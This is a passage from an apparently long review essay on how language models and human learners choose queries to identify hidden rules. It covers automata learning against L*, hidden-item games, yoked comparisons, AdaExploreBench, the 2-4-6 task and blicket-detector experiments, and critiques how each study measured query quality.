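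The study's definition of a wasted query is narrow. At step 3 of the example, TTT submits bba just after receiving it as a counterexample, yet the study gives TTT a rate of 0%, so repeating a counterexample evidently doesn't count. New strings with easily predicted answers don't count either. An agent that submitted b, bb, bbb and so on would also have a rate of 0% while learning almost nothing. The true share of wasted queries is therefore probably higher than the study's figures.

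The definition of "non-informative" is too broad in one respect. It includes Llama's proposal at step 7, which was certain to fail because it contradicted an earlier answer. But the proposal still gave Llama new evidence, because the counterexample, aa, was a string it had not tried.

The researchers interpret the rise over time as agents losing track of the evidence as it accumulates. But it may also reflect harder tasks, because the easier runs end early and those that last 60 steps mostly involve large automata that the agent hasn't solved. Comparing early and late queries within the same long runs would show how much of the rise comes from the length of the record.

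### Whether the models copied L*

The models have very likely seen descriptions of L* in their training data, so a good score could come from following a known procedure. Menaged and colleagues found no run in which a model made exactly the same sequence of queries as one of the algorithms. This is only weak evidence that the models weren't following one, because an agent that followed L* but tried the input symbols in a different order would also produce a different sequence.

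Two other findings don't depend on the order of the letters. The classical algorithms never make more equivalence queries than the hidden automaton has states, but Gemini 3.1 Pro exceeded this limit on 92.5% of the automata. Each automaton the algorithms propose also has more states than the one before, and Gemini broke this pattern in every run. Both differences appear in the example, where Gemini made three equivalence queries for a two-state automaton and proposed a one-state automaton in each of the first two.

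Gemini was therefore not running L* or TTT, even imperfectly. It may still have learned something useful from texts about them, such as the value of testing different continuations of a string. Its reliance on proposals made some sense under the rules of this test, since a counterexample can give much more information than a yes or no, and both kinds of query counted equally.

### How the set-up may have lowered the scores

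The agents worked under restrictions that many practical harnesses do not impose. The harness discarded the model's earlier reasoning, so at step 60 the model had to reconstruct its hypothesis from a list of 59 queries and answers. It also could not write notes or run code. With a code tool, a model that knows L* could have written the algorithm and fed it the answers.

These restrictions were hardest on the models without reasoning, which had to produce a whole automaton without any intermediate text. Their score of zero is therefore weak evidence of what they could do if they were allowed to write out their work. The only GPT model in the full test was one of these, so the full test did not measure how well OpenAI's reasoning models plan their queries. The 480 runs cost about $1,200, which may explain some of these gaps.

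*Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (Liu, Sala and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about GPT-5.4 with reasoning. The models in this study also had to identify the languages of hidden automata, which had 3 to 9 states, but they could not make membership queries. Instead, the model proposed a regular expression, a formula that describes a set of strings, and received counterexamples if it was wrong. A program checked each proposal against all the earlier examples, and the model could revise it up to three times before it went to the teacher.

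At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 identified 95.2% of the languages whose formulas had two levels of nested repetition, such as (a*b)*, where the star means "any number of times". At the medium setting, it identified 47.6% of them. With four levels of nesting, the highest setting still identified 85.7%. Each percentage is based on 21 languages, with one run per language.

These scores are much higher than those for random automata, but the task gave the models far more evidence. The teacher could return up to 250 counterexamples in each of 12 rounds, while few of the runs by Menaged and colleagues lasted more than 100 steps. The results show that a reasoning model can use a large amount of evidence if software catches its contradictions, but not that it can identify an automaton with few queries.

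Liu and colleagues also found that the depth of nesting predicted failure better than the number of states. They generated their simpler set of languages from small formulas, whereas a random automaton with nine states may need a very long formula. This could explain why nine states hindered GPT-5.4 much less than the models in the other study.

Language models have less difficulty with some other kinds of hidden rules than with automata. In *BBQ-Bench*, a test in which models choose inputs to identify a hidden function, Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.5% and several recent models did better than the human participants.

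### Models of autumn 2026 on a hidden machine

The most comparable results for newer models come from *Learn2Play Bench*, published in October 2026. In one of its games, Model Auditor, the agent investigates a machine with a hidden internal state. The machine takes inputs with three possible values, and its parts perform operations such as delaying an input by one step or adding inputs together. The agent has 40 probes and must then predict the machine's outputs over a ten-step exam. It faces a new machine in each of five episodes.

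Claude Opus 5 averaged 92.9 out of 100 with the Claude Code harness and 88.0 with the OpenCode harness. Kimi K3 averaged 90.0 with OpenCode. GPT-6 Astra averaged 62.3, but its three trials varied so much that the average means little. The human player with the best single score averaged 19.2, partly because some people tested less in later episodes.

Opus 5 averaged only 15.6 without code tools or memory of earlier episodes. It averaged 6.1 when given a full record of those episodes but still no code tools. Successful agents in this game wrote programs to infer the machine's rules and check their predictions. But Kimi K3 averaged 54.5 without tools or memory, so some models can do a fair amount of this work by reasoning alone.

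This doesn't mean that Opus 5 would match L* on random automata. An agent can pass Model Auditor's exam by predicting ten steps correctly, while passing an equivalence query requires the right answer for every possible string. The game also doesn't measure efficiency, because it gives no credit for using fewer than 40 probes.

### Measuring questions against an optimum

An agent searching for one item in a known set ideally needs log₂ of the number of items in yes-or-no questions. *Game of Thought* (2026) compared several methods for choosing a language model's questions, on tasks such as identifying a disease or a fault. In the worst case, all of them needed about two to three more turns than this optimum. The models didn't always propose a question that split the possibilities evenly, and no method of selecting among their questions could fully make up for that.

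*Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (2026) measured the information gain of each yes-or-no question in bits. Models with stronger reasoning gained more information per question, especially early in the game. Larger models generated better candidate questions, while smaller models partly made up for this by generating more candidates. The study compared a model's chosen question with the best candidate it had listed, so a model could get a perfect score for its choices without ever generating a good question.

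Fan and colleagues also recorded how many turns a model needs in their 474 hidden-item games. In a very simple game, the agent has to find a number from 1 to 4 and can ask whether it is odd and whether it is greater than 2. Those two questions are always enough to identify the number. They ran every game at five difficulty levels, for 2,370 instances in all. They also repeated the test with four of the models under two other conditions. In one, the model received the answers to all possible queries at the start. In the other, the game gave a wrong answer to the second query and corrected it on the next turn.

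| Model | Success (%) | Average turns when successful | Success with all answers given (%) | Success after a corrected answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.2 | 6.8 | 70.8 | 57.6 |
| Claude 4.5 | 73.6 | 12.9 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.5 | 6.9 | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2 | 7.9 | 54.8 | 36.7 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 45.5 | 13.6 | 42.5 | 40.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 44.1 | 7.4 | – | – |
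| Qwen3-max | 43.7 | 10.1 | 46.3 | 36.0 |

Fan and colleagues define efficiency as the success rate divided by the average number of turns in successful games. This measure doesn't compare a model with the best possible player, and it can favour a model that solves only the easy games. GPT-5.4 scores higher than Claude 4.5 (6.2 against 5.7), although it solves a third fewer games. Claude's additional successes may be in games that require more questions.

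Most of the failures in these games seem to come from how the models use evidence. When the models were given all the answers, GPT-5.4 gained less than six percentage points, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse than when it chose its own queries. Scores should have risen considerably if poor queries were the main problem, although a long list of answers may create difficulties of its own.

Some failures are unrelated to either ability. Gemini 3.1 Pro ran out of turns only once but broke the required answer format 316 times. If that count covers all 2,370 instances, format errors account for about half of its failures.

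The models were also poor at judging which evidence they needed. Fan and colleagues asked them to remove the answers unnecessary for the solution, then solve the game again with the rest. Gemini 3.1 Pro removed 83% of the answers on average, and its success rate fell from 70.8% to 48.9%.

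## Evidence the model gathers itself against evidence it is given

In 2025, Geng and colleagues tested whether a model learns more from queries it chooses than from observations it receives. They mainly used GPT-4o, a 2024 model without reasoning, so the scores are outdated. The experiment is still useful because it compared GPT-4o with an ideal learner and with copies of itself that received queries they had not chosen.

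There were three kinds of hidden system. The first was a set of 100 programs that transform a list of numbers, for example by returning its third element. The second was a set of 46 formal languages, each with a rule such as "some number of A's, then the same number of B's". The third was a utility function from economics, which gives a basket of goods a value:

U = (Σ aᵢ xᵢʳ)^(1/r)

Here xᵢ is the amount of good i, the weight aᵢ is how much that good matters, and r controls how easily one good can replace another. The model submits two baskets and learns which one has the higher value, but it has no access to U itself.

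For the programs and languages, GPT-4o described the rule in words, and another version of GPT-4o graded the description from 0 to 10. For programs, five of the ten points were for simplicity, so a correct but convoluted answer could lose up to half the points. For the utility function, the researchers measured the error in the model's estimates of the weights and r.

### Ten random observations and then a plateau

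In the passive condition, GPT-4o received between 2 and 100 random observations. For each kind of system, the researchers also ran a program that uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each possible rule. With very few observations, GPT-4o did better than the Bayesian program on list programs and languages, perhaps because it already had information about which rules people tend to write. But its scores levelled off after about ten observations, while the Bayesian program kept improving.

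The Bayesian program had a large advantage because the true rule was always among its candidates. This may explain why GPT-4o ended with lower scores, but it doesn't explain the plateau, since a learner that invents its own hypotheses should also benefit from more observations to check them against.

Ten observations also left more to learn. With four goods, positive weights in steps of 0.1 and ten possible values of r, there are 840 possible utility functions. Each comparison of two baskets provides about one bit at most, so even perfectly chosen comparisons can't reliably identify the function in fewer than ten, and random comparisons would take more.

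### Overcomplication and overlooking

Two people examined 20 of GPT-4o's failures on each kind of system and found two main types. In *overcomplication*, the model reads too much into the data and proposes a needlessly complex rule. In *overlooking*, it makes too little use of the data and settles for a vague or poorly supported rule. Overcomplication accounted for 17 of the 20 failures on list programs, and overlooking for 16 of the 20 on utility functions. Of the 20 failures on languages, 8 were overcomplication, 11 were overlooking, and 1 was neither.

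One of the list programs returned the third element. GPT-4o proposed that it sorted the list before doing so. The first observation in its data refutes this, because the program had returned 5 for the list 97, 53, 5, 33, 65, 62, 51, and sorting first would have given 51, the third-smallest number. Geng and colleagues count this as overcomplication, but the model also overlooked evidence, so the two types of error are less distinct than the counts suggest.

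In one example of overlooking, the true weights were 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, and r was 0.4. GPT-4o wrote that it had tested various combinations, and answered with weights of 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2 and an r of 0.5. These values predict the wrong winner for the first comparison in its data.

Both examples help to explain the plateau. A model that doesn't check its rule against the first observation will gain little from ninety more.

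### What GPT-4o gained from its own queries

In the active condition, GPT-4o started with ten random observations and then had up to 50 rounds of queries. Its scores rose with the number of rounds on all three kinds of system but remained below those of Bayesian inference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-R1 also benefited from queries in nearly every case. DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model of the four, made somewhat better use of extra passive observations but was not significantly better overall.

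In one run, queries helped GPT-4o refine its first description of a language. Each string in the language had some number of A's, then the same number of B's, then twice as many C's. GPT-4o first described the strings as A's, then B's, then C's, in varying numbers. After the system rejected ABCCCC and accepted AABBCCCC, GPT-4o stated the exact rule and confirmed it with ABCC.

For languages, the random observations included only strings that belong to the language, while queries also revealed strings that don't. If the rule is "some A's, then the same number of B's", no valid string can refute the broader rule "any number of A's, then any number of B's". A Bayesian learner can still dismiss the broader rule, because under that rule the two numbers would be very unlikely to match every time. A learner that doesn't consider such coincidences needs to see a string rejected, which it can do by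 submitting AAB. Some of the gain on languages may therefore come from rejected strings, and random data that included them might have helped too.

The benefit also varied with difficulty. It shrank as the list programs became more complex, but it grew with the number of goods in the utility function. Queries did not help in a fourth system, a board game in which the model had to find out how many pieces in a row were needed to win. For each query, the model had to set up a position and propose a move. The researchers suspect that this was too demanding and that the answers carried too little information.

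### The yoked comparison

Choosing queries could help because it produces better data, or because choosing improves the learner's thinking. Psychologists separate these explanations with a *yoked* design, in which one person chooses the observations and another receives the same ones. Geng and colleagues took the design from two studies of people, *Is it better to select or to receive?* (Markant and Gureckis, 2014) and *Category Learning Through Active Sampling* (2010). In the 2010 study, people learned to sort items into categories either by observing labelled items or by picking items and asking for their labels.

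MacDonald and Frank (2016) replicated the advantage of active learning in people. But people seem to gain little from queries someone else chose. One likely reason is that a query tests the hypotheses of the person who asks it. In the string puzzle, the query "baa" distinguished between the two rules the agent was considering. It doesn't help someone choose between "more a's than b's" and "contains an a", because the answer is yes under both rules.

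GPT-4o also did worse on all three kinds of system when it was given another copy's queries and answers than when it chose its own queries. Llama 3.3 70B learned about as much from GPT-4o's queries as from random observations, or slightly more, but always less than from its own queries. The queries were not consistently better than random observations for the Bayesian program either. The researchers conclude that much of the benefit of choosing queries comes from testing and refining one's own hypotheses.

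However, the active copy also wrote an analysis of the evidence about once every five queries, and the yoked copy received the queries and answers without these analyses. A comparison of ways to prompt the active copy shows that the analysis has an effect of its own.

| What GPT-4o wrote before its queries | Programs | Languages | Utility functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.4 | 24.1 | 34.8 |
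| Its current hypothesis in words | 47.6 | 28.6 | 38.8 |
| Its current hypothesis as a Python program | 19.2 | 22.8 | 39.9 |
| A free analysis of the evidence | 50.8 | 34.7 | 38.0 |

A free analysis added 3 to 11 points, even though the model chose its own queries in every row. The analysis probably accounts for some of the gap between the active and yoked copies.

There is another reason to think that the missing text explains the whole gap between the active and yoked copies. Gureckis and Markant (2012), in *Self-Directed Learning*, list better encoding and retention among the possible benefits of the act of choosing in people. A language model with frozen weights, however, can carry an earlier choice forward only as text in its context. If the yoked copy had also received the analysis, in the same format, its input would have matched the active copy's, and it should have given nearly the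 same answer.

A fairer test would let the yoked copy write its own analysis after every five observations. If it still did worse, the most likely reason would be that the other copy's queries were not suited to testing the yoked copy's hypotheses.

### Probing a hidden game player

GPT-4o could send any input directly to the hidden system. In *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, June 2026), the hidden system is a program that plays a game, and an agent can influence it only by writing opponents for it.

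The hidden programs come from a competition in which language models wrote players for five games, including poker and BattleSnake. There are 15 for each game, and the longest has more than 400 lines. Over five rounds, the agent sees the hidden program play 100 games against other players. In each round, the agent may also write up to five *probe opponents*, which are meant to lead the hidden program into situations that reveal how it plays. The agent must then submit a program that makes the same moves.

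The score measures the distance between the two programs' moves in the same positions, from 0 (identical) to 1 (a complete mismatch). In poker, betting 90 chips instead of 100 is a small error, while folding instead of betting scores 1. The agent starts with a simple working program. If that program's average distance from the hidden one is 0.5, and the agent's best version is at 0.15, the agent has closed 70% of the distance.

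Twelve models closed between 34% (GPT-oss-120b) and 72% (GPT-5) with a minimal harness. GPT-5.5 reached 83% with high reasoning effort in OpenAI's Codex harness. These scores count the best of the five rounds. They would be lower if only the last version counted, because the final version was worse than an earlier one for 16% to 55% of the hidden programs, depending on the model.

Even imperfect reconstructions were useful. Five models tried to write players that beat the hidden programs. Each model's players won more often when it had a reconstruction of the opponent than when it had no information, and more often still when it had the opponent's real code.

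Rahmani and colleagues ran four of the models with and without the probes to find out how much the probes contributed. The agents saw the same kind of passive games in both conditions.

| Model | Mean distance without probes | Mean distance with probes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.23 | 0.23 |

The researchers report that probing helped in 16 of the 20 combinations of model and game. But it did harm in five combinations according to their rounded distances, so it would have helped in at most 15. The average improvement was only 0.013.

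They also describe the gains as concentrated in the stronger models, but the figures support this only loosely. GPT-5, the strongest of the four, improved about a quarter as much as DeepSeek V4 Pro. Some of DeepSeek's improvement may also be due to chance. In poker, its mean distance was 0.12 without probes and 0.05 with them. The standard deviation without probes was 0.24, as we would expect if one of its 15 submissions had failed completely and the others were about as good as those with probes.

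Chance differences between runs are a wider problem, because each model had only one run per hidden program. When the researchers repeated the whole test five times with Gemma 4 31B, differences between the hidden programs explained about 85% of the variation in poker scores but only 7% in Halite, a game about controlling territory. A small gain in a single Halite run is therefore weak evidence of a real improvement.

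Still, there are good reasons to expect some models to benefit more than others. A probe opponent is a program, and it reveals nothing if it crashes. Gemma 4 31B had one of the highest failure rates, while GPT-5.5 had almost no failures. The models also wrote different kinds of opponents. GPT-5 wrote a BattleSnake player that avoided collisions, so that games would last longer and the hidden program would face more varied positions, while GPT-5.4-mini often submitted an opponent that did nothing.

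The agents also had less to gain from probes than GPT-4o had from its queries. A hundred games against varied opponents already show the hidden program in many situations, and an agent could add at most 25 more.

### Rules that change without notice

An agent that has learned a rule may have to notice when the rule stops being true. *AdaExploreBench*, from October 2026, tests this with 256 simulated decision tasks in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity and manufacturing. In one, the agent schedules factory orders. Each case describes an order with eight numbers, such as the remaining hours of labour, and the agent picks one of four actions, from keeping the current sequence to moving the order to another production line. Only three of the eight numbers matter, and the agent doesn't know which.

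The rule belongs to one of four families. The instructions explain all four but don't reveal which is the right one. Suppose the three relevant numbers are 0.6, −0.4 and 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1. All thresholds are 0, and higher numbers favour a stronger action.

| Family | How the numbers combine | Result in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | Weighted sum | 0.13, with equal weights |
| Conjunctive | The weakest condition decides | −0.4 |
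| Disjunctive | The strongest condition decides | 0.6 |
| Lexicographic | The first number in a fixed order that is clearly above or below its threshold decides | 0.2, if the third number comes first |

A higher result requires a stronger action. A well-chosen probe can tell some of the families apart. For example, raising the first number from 0.6 to 0.8 changes the additive and disjunctive results but not the other two.

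The agent decides 96 cases in 12 batches. Before each batch, it can design up to 16 cases of its own and see how good each of the four actions would be in them. After the fifth, sixth or seventh batch, the rule changes. One of the three relevant numbers is replaced by another number, and the effect of one of the other two reverses. The agent is told in its instructions that the rule may change, but not whether or when it will.

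The harness keeps the agent's probes in the context but deletes the cases the agent has decided, leaving only their payoffs, so the agent has to rely on probes for its evidence. In the table, a score of 0 means random choices and 100 means the best action every time.

| Model | Normal score | Probes per task | Score with past cases kept | Score with a fixed rule | Score with forced probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
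| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3 | 88 | – | – | – |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9 | 99 | 66.6 | 62.5 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9 | 113 | 70.3 | 67.6 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7 | 42 | 33.8 | 50.6 | 38.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1 | 23 | 51.5 | 41.1 | 32.3 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 20.6 | 13 | 36.5 | 22.8 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3 | 8 | 28.2 | 12.4 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 5 | 13.8 | 8.7 | 4.1 |

With a fixed rule, scores rose by an average of 6.2 points across six of the models, or 5.3 if Qwen3.5-9B is included. Almost all of the gain came from three models. The weakest models hardly learned the first rule, so changing it could hardly lower their scores. GPT-6 Sol gained only 0.6 points, although it needed far fewer probes when the rule stayed the same.

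The six models that did clearly better than chance lost an average of 27 points in the first batch after the rule changed, and none had fully recovered by the end. An agent could detect the change by repeating just one old probe before each batch, because a different answer to the same case proves that the rule has changed. GPT-6 Luna repeated fewer than one old probe per task on average, and in 66% of the tasks its description of the relevant numbers and their effects was the same before and after the change.

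The models identified 34% of the changes in which a different number began to matter, but only 11% of those in which a familiar number reversed its effect. In the factory task, GPT-6 Sol ran two probes that differed only in the trend of the line's output. The results showed that a rising trend now favoured stronger action, the opposite of the earlier rule. GPT-6 Sol still acted as if a falling trend favoured stronger action. It chose the strongest action for an order on a line whose output was falling steeply and received almost the lowest possible payoff.

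### Extra evidence and forced probing

When the harness kept past cases visible, scores rose by an average of 9.4 points across the same six models, or 10.3 across seven. When it required a minimum number of probes before every batch, the seven models ran an average of 63 probes per task, up from 43, but their scores fell slightly. GPT-6 Luna tripled its probes and lost 3 points, while GPT-6 Sol lost 8.

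When models chose how much to probe, those that probed more scored much higher. Results from the forced condition suggest this is mostly because capable models probe more, and that extra probes do little to help a model that would not have chosen to make them.

The researchers infer that the models can learn from good evidence but are bad at choosing informative probes, though they acknowledge that they did not measure the quality of the probes directly. Their other results make this explanation less convincing, because the models made much better decisions with past cases in view but were hardly any better at identifying which numbers mattered. When asked to identify those numbers, the seven models averaged 59.9% accuracy in the normal condition and 60.4% with past cases in view.

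The past cases may have helped in a simpler way. They came from the same source as the future cases, so an agent could look for a similar past case and repeat what had worked. It could also have used them to improve its estimates of weights and thresholds, and the question about relevant numbers would not detect that improvement. GPT-6 Sol's mistake in the factory shows that an agent can choose an informative probe and then draw the wrong conclusion, as some agents did with hidden automata.

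Past cases can also mislead a model. When given them, Qwen3.8-27B cut its probes from 42 to 17 per task and almost never repeated an earlier probe after the rule changed. It was the only model whose score fell, probably because it kept relying on evidence from before the change.

### Why both kinds of evidence can help

GPT-4o learned more from its own queries than from random observations, yet the agents in *AdaExploreBench* improved when they received past cases they had not asked for. These results are compatible because GPT-4o's queries replaced further random observations, whereas the agents in *AdaExploreBench* received the past cases in addition to their own probes. In *RevengeBench*, the agents kept their passive games and could add probes. An agent can benefit from adding either kind of evidence, since each gives it more to learn from.

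The tests also measure different kinds of knowledge. GPT-4o had to state the rule, and a single rejected string can show that a statement is wrong. In *AdaExploreBench*, the agent has to make good decisions in ordinary cases, and similar past cases help even an agent that has misunderstood the rule. This may be why extra evidence helped so much more there than in the hidden-item games of Fan and colleagues, which require an exact solution.

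Rustagi, Sohn and colleagues report results in *CFLBench* that seem to show a large disadvantage for active learning. They invented 19 small programming languages with similar commands but different rules for which command runs next. For each language, models face two passive tasks, which they can solve by generalising from examples, and two active tasks, where writing test programs and observing the results should help.

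| Model | Passive tasks solved (%) | Active tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 94.7 | 60.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94.7 | 42.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.2 | 31.6 |

But the passive and active tasks are different, so we can't conclude from the gap that choosing one's own tests is worse than receiving results. Rustagi and colleagues designed the active tasks so that examples alone would not be enough, and these tasks may be harder in other ways too. In a yoked version, a second model would receive the first model's test programs and their outputs and try to solve the same active tasks. This could separate the effect of choosing tests from the effect of task difficulty.

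## Forming a hypothesis and trying to refute it

GPT-4o seemed to learn more from its own queries largely because they tested its hypotheses. But a query can fit a hypothesis without testing it, and people often miss the difference. The psychologist Peter Wason showed this in 1960 with an experiment that researchers now repeat with language models.

### The 2-4-6 task

Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, and asked them to find it by proposing other triples. He told them whether each triple followed the rule. They had up to 45 minutes, and could announce a rule at any time and continue if it was wrong. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order". *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only six people got it right with their first announcement, although 21 found it eventually.

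Suppose a participant thinks the rule is "even numbers that go up by two". The triples 8, 10, 12 and 20, 22, 24 fit this hypothesis, but Wason would say yes to both whether the rule was this one or "increasing numbers", so the participant can't tell from his answers which rule is right. The triple 1, 2, 3 doesn't fit the hypothesis, so a yes would refute it.

Wason counted how often people proposed triples that contradicted their current hypothesis (incompatible tests) and triples that fit it (compatible tests). People whose first announced rule was right had made 1.79 incompatible tests for every compatible one, compared with 0.24 for the others. The task became a standard example of *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a belief rather than challenges it.

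### When testing expected cases works

Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued in 1987 that testing cases one expects to fit the rule, called a *positive test strategy*, is not necessarily a bias. Jhaveri and colleagues explain that such a test can refute a hypothesis if the hidden rule is narrower than the hypothesis.

For example, a machine accepts some of the whole numbers from 1 to 100, and the agent's hypothesis is that these are the multiples of 4. The table shows how many numbers of each kind would prove the hypothesis wrong.

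| Hidden rule | Refuting numbers among the 25 that fit the hypothesis | Refuting numbers among the 75 that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | 0 | 25 |
| Multiples of 8 | 13 | 0 |
| Multiples of 6 | 17 | 8 |

An agent that hypothesizes "multiples of 4" can run positive tests, on numbers that fit the hypothesis, or negative tests, on numbers that don't. If the hidden rule is "even numbers", the machine accepts every multiple of 4, so positive tests can never refute the hypothesis. If the hidden rule is "multiples of 8", only positive tests can refute it. If it is "multiples of 6", a random positive test refutes the hypothesis 68% of the time and a random negative test 11% of the time. Positive tests are therefore a sensible habit when the hidden rule accepts few inputs.

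In Wason's task, the numbers 2, 4, 6 suggest a narrow hypothesis, while the true rule is very broad. An agent doesn't know in advance whether its hypothesis is too narrow, so it should test both examples that fit the hypothesis and examples that don't. Better still, it can think of a rival rule and choose a query on which the two rules disagree. Selecting queries by expected information gain favors these, whether the agent expects a yes or a no.

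### Language models on the 2-4-6 task

*WILT* (Banatt, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) was an early version for language models, with 50 hidden rules about three numbers. A model could test up to 30 triples and then had one chance to state the rule as code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 14 of the 50 rules. It got another 10 nearly right, as x < y < z would be if the rule were x ≤ y ≤ z. Testing 2, 2, 3 would distinguish those two rules. Weaker models often wasted tests. DeepSeek-V2.5 used about 27 per rule, almost 10 of them repeats.

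Banatt and colleagues also saw confirmation bias, in that models kept proposing triples that fit a plausible first idea. Jhaveri and colleagues measured this bias in eleven model configurations, counting a model with and without reasoning as two. They chose starting triples that each fit four rules, one of which is the hidden rule. The triple −9, 55, −71, for instance, fits "all odd", "the middle number is the largest", "mixed signs" and "at least one multiple of 3". For 45 rounds, the model alternates between guessing the rule and testing a triple, and it succeeds if any of its guesses is right.

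They also tried two prompts developed for people. *Think-in-Opposites* tells the model to pick a property of the last triple and propose a triple with the opposite property. *Dual-Goal* tells it to find two rules, one for "DAX" triples and one for "MED" triples, where a MED triple is any triple that breaks the hidden rule. The table shows eight of the configurations, each with 80 games per prompt.

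| Model | Reasoning | Success (%) | Incompatible tests per compatible test | Success with Think-in-Opposites (%) | Success with Dual-Goal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 73 | 0.66 | 78 | 78 |
| QwQ-32B | Yes | 50 | 0.36 | 59 | 58 |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 41 | 0.14 | 61 | 60 |
| Qwen3-32B | No | 33 | 0.50 | 36 | 10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 21 | 0.37 | 38 | 20 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 21 | 0.15 | 36 | 40 |
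| GPT-4o | No | 11 | 0.25 | 16 | 14 |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 6 | 0.35 | 6 | 8 |

All eleven configurations made more compatible tests than incompatible ones, and those that made more incompatible tests tended to succeed more often. Jhaveri and colleagues report that the prompts raised average success from 42% to 56%. These averages match those of the six configurations with reasoning. In the five without reasoning, average success was 19% with the ordinary prompt, 25% with Think-in-Opposites and 13% with Dual-Goal.

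Factors other than confirmation bias also limit the models. When Qwen3-32B reasons, it makes far fewer incompatible tests for each compatible one than when it doesn't, yet it solves more games. Reasoning may make it better at inferring a rule from the same answers, or at thinking of the right rule.

The ratio is also a poor general measure of good querying. Most of the hidden rules here are broad, so incompatible tests are usually the useful ones. If the hidden rules were narrow, a model that made only incompatible tests would have a perfect ratio but might never get a result that contradicts its hypothesis.

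### "Any of these" or "all of these together"

Developmental psychologists study a similar problem with the *blicket detector*, a machine that switches on when certain objects, called blickets, are placed on it. Any one blicket is enough under the OR rule, while the AND rule requires all the blickets to be on the machine together. The learner has to find out which objects are blickets and which rule applies.

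Earlier experiments found that adults tend to assume the OR rule, while four-year-olds readily infer AND when the evidence supports it. In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that most language models resemble the adults. When the models could run their own experiments, they were worse at identifying the blickets under AND than under OR, especially with eight objects instead of four. A program that maximised expected information gain solved both kinds of problem every time.

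The models had trouble both choosing queries and drawing conclusions from the results. When GX-Chen and colleagues gave them the program's observations, they did better under the AND rule, but only DeepSeek's reasoning model came close to a perfect score. That model had sometimes explored less efficiently than an agent that moved objects at random.

Identifying the blickets need not take more tests under the AND rule than under OR. Suppose A and B are the blickets among four objects. Under OR, testing each object alone identifies them, because A and B switch the machine on and C and D don't. Under AND, all four of these tests fail, which shows that the machine needs at least two objects together, but not which ones. Four tests are still enough under AND if each test uses all the objects except one. The machine stays off when A or B is left out and comes on when C or D is left out. People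 and models may need more tests for AND because they start with single objects, a method suited to OR.

In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) let adults and six models run their own tests on four objects, two of them blickets, and decide when to stop. The results below cover 51 people and 24 runs per model for each rule. Success means naming both the blickets and the rule.

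| Learner | Success under OR (%) | Success under AND (%) | Average tests in successful AND runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 | 92 | 10.4 |
| People | 94 | 67 | 11.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 96 | 63 | 10.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79 | 42 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek (reasoning) | 100 | 33 | 8.0 |
| o4-mini | 75 | 25 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek (chat) | 46 | 4 | 12.0 |

Every learner did worse under AND, but GPT-5 did only slightly worse. Samiei and colleagues conclude that models still lag behind the best human explorers. That comparison is unfair to the models, because the researchers chose the "top" people for their perfect answers. GPT-5 did better than the average person and needed slightly fewer tests.

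Another group of participants watched someone else's tests. They identified the blickets under AND 45% of the time, compared with 69% for those who ran their own. A third group proposed tests but saw the results of another person's tests, and identified the blickets 12% of the time. They may have done worse than the people who only watched because they mistook these results for the results of the tests they had proposed.

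GX-Chen and colleagues attribute the models' preference for OR to a skewed starting belief. To correct this, they have the model list many distinct hypotheses, treat them as equally likely and choose actions that eliminate as many as possible. They report that this significantly reduces the bias. The method in *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) also keeps several hypotheses at once, each with a description in words and a program. It weights each one by its simplicity and its fit to the evidence. A language model then proposes experiments, and the method calculates which one best separates the remaining hypotheses.

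Think-in-Opposites also helped on a version of the blicket task with up to eight objects. It raised the success rate of Qwen3-32B with reasoning from 57% to 86%, but a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning improved only from 41% to 43%. Jhaveri and colleagues then trained Qwen3 models on queries the models had produced with this prompt in the number task. Without the prompt, the trained models did better on the blicket task than the untrained ones, but not as well as with it.

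### Early hypotheses about hidden functions

In *BBQ-Bench* (January 2026), Wu, Zhang and Zhang tested ten models on 20 hidden functions, half on numbers and half on strings. In each round, the model submits queries, updates a scratchpad of at most 300 words, and predicts the function's output for a set of test inputs. It may run Python code at each stage. The model solves the task when all its predictions in a round are right. It has up to 20 rounds for a string function and 30 for a number function.

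Gemini 3 Pro, which had the highest score, reached a 60% success rate with half as many queries as the next most efficient model. It identified 3a − 10b + 5c in three queries and the cubic 6x³ − 9x² + 2x + 3 in four. In another task, it used binary search to search for the threshold above which a function returns 1.

GPT-5.1 also did better than the human baseline of 12 first-year MIT students, while the Claude models did worse. But the comparison favours the models, because the students had to state the function and the models only had to predict outputs. The models could also get hints from the test inputs. In one task, GPT-5.1 was investigating repeated letters when it saw that many test strings contained "ab", and it immediately switched to the correct rule, that the output depends on whether the string contains "ab".

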